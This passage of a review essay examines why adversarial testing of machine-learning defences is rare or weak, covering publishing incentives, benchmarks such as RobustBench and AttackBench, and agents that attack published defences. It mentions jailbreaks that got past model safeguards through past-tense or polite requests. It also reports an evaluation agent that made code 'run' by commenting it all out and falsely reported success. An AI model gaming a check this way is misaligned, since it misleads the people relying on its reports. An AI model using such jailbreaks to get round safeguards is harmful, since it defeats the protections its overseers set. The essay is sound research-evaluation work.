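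One objection to Zhang's conclusion is that attacks should come first, since nobody can defend a system without knowing how it fails. Zhang accepts this for new subjects but not for older ones, such as adversarial examples, where researchers have studied the threats for years. He adds that the gap should have narrowed as the field matured, but it widened. This second point is weaker than it looks, because the field kept taking up new kinds of systems, each of which needed its own early research on attacks.

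The other objection is that companies need help deploying existing defences more than they need new papers. Zhang partly agrees and extends his proposal to include engineering and maintenance. But he argues that public research is still necessary, because outsiders can't examine or improve a defence that a company keeps to itself.

He does not propose a specific way to reward defence research, and some rewards would make weak tests even more attractive. In the invented example, raising every defence paper's chance of publication by half would lift it from 0.30 to 0.45 with the weak test, but only from 0.13 to about 0.20 with the strong one. A reward that depends on the quality of the test would avoid this.

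A surplus of attack papers doesn't mean that adversarial tests are common. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers in a year, with 15 on attacks, 10 on defences and 975 on other methods, and 20 of those 975 include an adversarial test. If the number of attack papers doubles, the attack-to-defence ratio rises from 1.5 to 3, but 955 of the papers on other methods still have no adversarial test. The ten defences may not get any further testing either, since the new attacks may all target systems without a defence.

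### What companies choose to learn and publish

Researchers at companies face other pressures. Several participants in the workshop that Musser and colleagues describe felt that flaws in AI systems attract more attention than ordinary software flaws, which gives companies a strong reason not to disclose them. Musser and colleagues add that some organisations may prefer not to know about such flaws, and so may spend too little on looking for them. Repairing a flaw can require expensive retraining, so a company that finds one may have to choose between paying to retrain the model and keeping a product it knows is vulnerable.

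This account of companies' motives is plausible, but no one at the workshop measured how common those motives are. Participants also disagreed about flaws that have no good fix. Some thought companies would be less willing to disclose them, while others thought users would have a greater need to know.

The most detailed reports of publishing restrictions concern Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former staff, that the company had tightened its vetting of research papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to Sada El-Balad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*.

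DeepMind reportedly stopped some papers about weaknesses in AI models. One suggested that Google's Gemini model was less capable and less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4. Another described security flaws in ChatGPT, and the company reportedly worried that OpenAI would see it as hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also mentions both kinds of paper. If these accounts are right, a company may have reasons to withhold adversarial results that expose weaknesses in either its own model or a competitor's.

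According to Sada El-Balad, a person close to DeepMind disputed this, saying the company does not block security research but gives other companies time to repair a flaw before publishing it. The outlets all rely on the same original report, so their agreement does not make the claim more certain. The report also does not show how many adversarial tests the rules have affected.

In October 2025, six months after the report, a team that included DeepMind researchers published successful attacks on 12 language-model defences. DeepMind therefore probably has no complete ban on such research, though the paper can't show what else the company held back.

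Restrictions on publishing may also affect who works at a company, because researchers build their careers on publications. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind was hiring about two researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, down from roughly 12. Zeki, which compiled the figures, noted that the drop coincided with the tighter rules and suggested that they may have made the company less attractive. Anthropic and Meta were also recruiting heavily from DeepMind, so the rules may have contributed little to the drop.

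Four anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI said that it had only widened its economic research team's scope. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, said when he left in 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics important to him. Neither article mentions adversarial tests, so both are only indirect evidence about security research.

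Contracts can discourage employees from speaking even after they leave. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes a clause in some British DeepMind contracts that forbids staff from ever criticising the company. In autumn 2026, after staff protested, a Google executive told them the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google also removed the lifetime restriction for new employees but did not change existing contracts. British law already voids such a clause where it would prevent certain public-interest disclosures, such as those about health and safety dangers. A former employee who wanted to publish a jailbreak would still have to judge whether it qualified, and might well decide not to take the risk.

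## What has been tried to get more and better adversarial tests

Some researchers have built tools that make a decent adversarial test easier to run. Others want conferences and funders to change authors' incentives to run one. The tools are more developed than the incentive proposals, and there is some evidence of how well they work, but there is little evidence that either approach has led authors to publish more or stronger tests.

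### RobustBench and other fixed suites

A standard suite of attacks makes results comparable. If one author reports 60% robust accuracy after 20 attack steps and another reports 55% after 1,000 steps with restarts, the second defence may well be better, but readers can't tell. RobustBench runs the same attacks within the same limits on every model. It also saves authors outside the specialty from choosing and tuning attacks.

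Schwinn and colleagues describe such leaderboards as the field's response to faulty evaluations. By excluding defences that are hard to test, the leaderboards reward researchers for building ones that others can check, but a good defence of an excluded type gets no score.

Scores on RobustBench have risen slowly. The top CIFAR-10 entry in an early version had a robust accuracy of 66.56%, and a 2023 model that Talluri took from the leaderboard has 70.69%. This slow progress is more believable than the near-perfect results that kept failing re-tests. It doesn't show that authors now test better elsewhere, because the leaderboard covers only models its maintainers accept.

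A fixed suite can't replace adaptive attacks, partly because developers can run it as often as they like while they work. If a developer tries 30 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of making the suite's attacks fail, the chance that at least one will do so is 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰). The developer may then believe that this change made the model robust.

Suites also go out of date. Talluri cites a newer attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, though he doesn't say by how much. He also cites MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Under the worst of these attacks, the models were less accurate than random guessing, which is possible because an attacker looks for changes that make the model wrong, while random guesses are sometimes right. A leaderboard that allows only small changes to each pixel is therefore weak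 evidence of how models handle other kinds of attack.

Schwinn and colleagues want similar leaderboards for language models. They also ask reviewers to discourage attacks that have no open code or don't belong to an established testing framework. Taken literally, this rule would count against adaptive attacks, which are redesigned for one particular defence and are often the strongest test available. Since Schwinn and colleagues still consider these attacks crucial, it would be more sensible to ask only that researchers publish the code for them.

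### How AttackBench scores attacks

AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, ranks attack implementations rather than defences. It is meant to keep authors from using a faulty implementation of a good attack, which would make their models look more robust than they are.

AttackBench allows every attack the same number of forward and backward passes, so that none scores higher by using more computation. It records each attack's best result from any point in the run, and measures the model's accuracy under attack at a range of limits on how much the attack may change the input. It then combines the results of all the attacks into a curve of the best known result at each limit. The closer an attack's curve is to this one, the higher its "local optimality", which runs from 0 to 1.

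The following example uses invented numbers and only three limits, for a model that is 90% accurate without an attack.

| | Accuracy, small limit | Accuracy, medium limit | Accuracy, large limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best known result | 70% | 40% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Attack A | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0.80 |
| Attack B | 72% | 70% | 70% | 0.39 |
| No attack | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Attack A misses the best known result by 5, 10 and 15 points, or 30 in total. Doing nothing misses it by 150 in total. A simple score for A is 1 − 30/150, or 0.80. Attack B misses by 92 points in total and scores 0.39, even though it beats A at the small limit. An author who compared the two attacks only at that limit would wrongly choose B.

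Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks on nine networks and ranked them by "global optimality", an attack's average score across all the networks. A handful did consistently well, including APGD, Croce and Hein's variant of projected gradient descent. Some library versions of the attacks crashed under certain conditions.

The score's main weakness is that the best known result comes from the same attacks that AttackBench ranks. If a defence hides its gradients from all of them, that result will greatly overstate the defence's robustness, and a useless attack can score close to 1. An attack that does well on the nine existing networks may also fail on a new defence, so the ranking gives authors a sound attack to start from, but they still have to adapt it to the defence they are testing.

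### Agents that attack published defences

Adapting an attack normally takes an expert. AutoAdvExBench, which Carlini and colleagues published in 2025, measures whether agents based on language models can do it. They managed to run the code from 46 papers, which gave them 51 implementations because some papers propose several defences and some defences have more than one implementation. They added 24 defences from a self-study course at Google, whose creators had rewritten published defences as short, tidy exercises.

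The agent receives the defence's code, a working version of the model, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much it can change them. It returns the altered pictures, and a program measures the model's accuracy on them, so no judge has to decide what counts as harm. The agent breaks a defence if accuracy falls below half its original value. If the agent returns the pictures unchanged, average accuracy is 85.8%.

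General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works in four stages: it gets the model to run in a standard form, makes it produce a gradient, tries a single-step attack, and extends the attack to many steps. The table shows how many of the 51 real implementations the agent got through each stage when using different language models.

| Step completed | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
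|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model runs | 12 | 18 | 15 | 31 |
| Gradient available | 9 | 14 | 12 | 22 |
| Single-step attack | 6 | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| Many-step attack | 5 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke the most real implementations, 11 of 51, along with 13 of the 24 exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises but only 6 of the real implementations, although the paper gives 9 in one place. A high score on the tidy exercises therefore did not reliably predict performance on real research code.

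Most failures came early and had little to do with the strength of the defence. For 20 of the 51 implementations, the best agent couldn't get the code to run in the standard form. No agent broke any of the 16 written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. The later failures matter more for adaptive testing. When a defence had misleading gradients, the best agent never worked out how to fix them, and fixing them is often the hardest part of an expert's job.

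Published attacks had already broken some of the defences, and the language models may have seen those papers in training. This probably didn't raise the scores much, since giving the agent the earlier attack paper hardly improved its results.

The models in this experiment date from early 2025 or earlier, and agents have become much better at programming since. Talluri still cites the original scores in 2026, but they are best treated as a baseline. A current agent would probably get many more of the old programs to run, and might also find some of the fixes.

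### Auto-ART

Talluri built Auto-ART, which contains more than 50 attacks, to automate a whole evaluation. It screens a model before attacking it, runs attacks under several kinds of limit, reports the worst result as well as the average, and relates the findings to official requirements such as the EU's AI Act.

Part of the screening checks, without running an attack, how well the network separates the classes. The software does this using the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. If the class centres are on average 10 units apart, and pictures lie on average 3 units from the centre of their own class, the score is (10 − 3)/10, or 0.7. The idea is that an attacker has to move a picture further when the classes are well separated.

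Talluri tested the score on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. It ranked more than 90% of the pairs of models in the same order as AutoAttack did. That is encouraging, but he chose the score's thresholds using the same ten models. These were also established models that had already been through a strong test, so the experiment doesn't show that the score can catch defences that only look robust, which is the main use of a screening tool.

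The screening also looks for gradient masking, and Talluri reports that it detects 92% of known cases. That is 11 of only 12 cases, and he had picked the threshold to reach at least 92%. The formula averages the size of the gradient and, oddly, treats a *large* value as a warning, so a defence that rounds its input would pass because its gradient is zero. Auto-ART also compares white-box with black-box attacks, which could expose such a defence, but it flags a model only if two of its three warning signs appear.

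The claim that Auto-ART is 30 times faster than AutoAttack applies only to the screening. A full Auto-ART run on the largest model took 863 seconds, about six times faster than AutoAttack's 5,420. The two also run different attacks, so part of the speedup may come from weaker testing.

The most useful result is that accuracy fell by an average of 23.5 percentage points when Talluri measured it under the worst of several kinds of limit on changes to the input, instead of only the usual kind. In the abstract, he calls this the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but in the experiments that gap is 11.2 points. Both figures depend on how large a change he allowed under each kind of limit, since allowing larger changes lowers any model's measured accuracy.

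### Whether cheap attacks remove the cost barrier

Running the AutoAdvExBench agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the language model. The agent took one to just over two days to work through all 75 defences on a machine with one GPU, or 19 to 45 minutes per defence. The price of an automated attack is therefore now a weak reason not to run one on small image classifiers.

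Agents save less when they test defences of language models. An agent can replace some of the researcher's time, but it still has to query the defended model, often many thousands of times. The defence's author has the most to gain from a cheap agent, because outsiders must first get the defence's code to run.

The larger problem is that a weak agent's failure to break a defence is very little evidence that the defence is sound. Suppose 80 of 100 new defences are weak, and an agent breaks 21% of the weak ones and none of the sound ones. It breaks about 17 defences, and 63 of the 83 that survive are still weak. A defence that passes therefore has a 76% chance of being weak, compared with 80% before the test. An agent that breaks 90% of weak defences would reduce that chance to 29%.

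Cheap testing also doesn't give authors a reason to publish bad results. It would change more if conferences ran an agent on every submitted defence, because authors would then want to find the weaknesses first. Organisers would have to keep improving the agent, or developers would tune their defences to it, as they can with a fixed suite. Organisers would also have to treat a pass as ruling out only easy attacks.

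### Checklists and artifact evaluation

Conferences can also change their rules, for example by adding a checklist that asks authors to state their threat model and say whether they adapted the attack to the defence. This helps when an author has forgotten something, and it gives reviewers a definite question to ask. But SABRE counted AutoAttack as an adaptive attack, so its authors could have ticked the box in good faith. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) adds that checklists take a lot of effort and duplicate work, and that evaluators have not widely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand.

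In artifact evaluation, authors submit their code, data and instructions, and volunteers check whether the code runs and reproduces the published results. Papers that pass receive a badge. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that many leading security conferences now offer artifact evaluation, but that it is optional and often happens only after a paper is accepted.

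Working code would remove one of the main obstacles to re-testing. Heye and colleagues cite a study in which Olszewski and others examined 744 security papers involving AI, published between 2013 and 2022. Only 298 came with code or other artifacts. Olszewski's team could run 46% of these, and only 20% of the programs it tested gave the published results. The checks took more than eight person-years.

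The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from software engineering, where Liu and others (also cited by Heye and colleagues) examined 1,487 artifacts from 2017 to 2022 and found no significant improvement in overall quality. The study wasn't about adversarial tests and can't show what would have happened without artifact evaluation, but it is a reason not to expect too much from badges.

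Heye and colleagues tried to use language models to reduce the work of checking whether a paper's code runs. In their system, one model reads the paper and instructions to predict whether the code will run, and an agent then tries to install and run it. On 126 papers from Olszewski's study, the system agreed with the human verdict 72.2% of the time. Always answering "does not run" would have been right slightly more often, 73.8% of the time, because 93 of the 126 programs did not run.

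In a separate test on 130 papers, the first stage rejected only six, and three of those had working code. The full system got nine of the 33 working programs to run, and it wrongly reported success for another 11. During development, the agent once got a program to run without errors by commenting out all of its code. Heye and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model, so a newer one might do considerably better.

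Another part of their system checks papers for the pitfalls that Arp and colleagues had recorded in 30 security papers. It was at least 90% accurate for seven of the eight pitfalls that had enough examples. But it was trained on ten of the 30 papers and tested on only the other 20, so a single paper changes the accuracy by five percentage points.

Even perfect artifact evaluation would not catch weak attacks. If a paper reports 90% robust accuracy after ten attack steps, a volunteer who runs the code will also get 90%, and the paper will receive its badge. The code is valuable because other people can change the attack.

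### Refutations and specialist conferences

Some researchers have proposed that machine learning conferences add a track for refutations and critiques, where people could publish the refutation of a single defence. Ideally the track would also accept reports of defences that survived a serious attack, because a record of only failures can't show which ideas work. Cheap AI agents might produce very many refutations, so reviewers would probably have to ask for an explanation of why the defence failed, as well as a lower robustness score.

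A specialist conference can find reviewers who know how evaluations fail. The main example is the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), which publishes criticism of evaluation practice. Three of the 16 reviews that Zhang analysed appeared there. One is about pitfalls in evaluating black-box attacks, and another argues that research on membership inference against language models is "rushing nowhere", partly because its tests are weak.

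These papers show that such criticism can be published, but not that authors act on it. A specialist venue also does little to improve the large majority of papers, which are on other subjects. The author of a new image classifier will probably submit it to a general conference, where the reviewers may never have attacked a model.

### Evaluation Cards

In June 2026, Ghosh and colleagues presented a system that tries to improve reporting without asking authors to fill in another form. It automatically collects published results and information about models and benchmarks, and puts them into a common format. For each result, it shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether others got a different one.

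Ghosh and colleagues applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, and this lack of independent checks matters most in adversarial testing.

The first figure may partly reflect how the data reached the system. If a paper gives a setting in its appendix but the system's source database omits it, the card will show the setting as missing. For pairs that both a developer and an outsider had tested, developers' results included none of the basic settings, while outsiders' results included 16.6% of them. The zero could mean that developers never report these settings or that the system doesn't find them.

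For most tests, the basic settings are only the maximum length of the reply and the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. For agents, the card also covers the testing software, the plan and the limits of the evaluation. None of these describes an attacker, so a useful card for an adversarial test would have to give the threat model, the number of attempts, whether anyone adapted the attack, and how often the judge was wrong.

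The cards have no pass mark or penalty. Ghosh and colleagues want to make gaps visible and let readers draw their own conclusions. Their interviewees generally liked the cards, but that isn't evidence that evaluators will report more. The system is also too new for a meaningful comparison of reporting before and after its introduction.

### Test beds, prizes and bounties

Funders can pay for tests that don't advance academic careers. A public test bed would give researchers a defended system to attack, computing power, and a fixed version of the model. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that companies contribute models that hide a key, so that outsiders can test attacks on realistic defences without learning how the companies' own safeguards work. But each company would choose which model to offer, and that model might not resemble the one its customers use.

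Prizes and bounties pay people for breaking a system, whether or not the method is new, so they suit attempts to refute a single defence. But they have to be large enough to attract skilled people, who may need weeks of work, as the winners of the 2021 phishing contest did. If nobody claims a small prize, the defence may be strong, or the people who could have broken it may have had better-paid work.

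A bounty also pays for one successful attack, but estimating an attack success rate requires data on the failed attempts too. Organisers can solve this by recording every attempt and publishing how many people took part and how long they spent, which makes an unclaimed prize much better evidence that the system is robust.

### Better measurement or better rewards

Zhang wants the field to reward defence research more, including realistic evaluation of defences, but does not say how. Schwinn and colleagues blame much of the past decade's lack of progress on researchers who pursued better benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation. They want researchers to work on simpler problems where progress is easy to measure.

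For language models, Schwinn and colleagues are probably right that reliable evaluation should come before funding. Funders can't reward good defences unless they can recognise them, and an attack success rate from an unreliable judge is a poor basis for that. If funding came first, much of it would go to defences that had passed weak tests.

The history of image classifiers suggests that clear objectives are not enough, though. Researchers had them for years and still published dozens of defences that later attacks broke. Clear objectives did allow outsiders to prove that the defences had failed, but whether anyone bothers to depends on rewards. For images, Zhang's proposal therefore addresses the more urgent problem.

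Simple objectives can also miss real weaknesses. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that people discovered by hand that they could get past the safeguards of most leading models at the time by putting a harmful request in the past tense or simply asking politely. Automated attacks on a narrow target had not revealed this. A funder who paid only for progress on simple, measurable tasks would give nobody a reason to look for such tricks, so some money should go to open-ended red teaming, even though its results are harder to compare.
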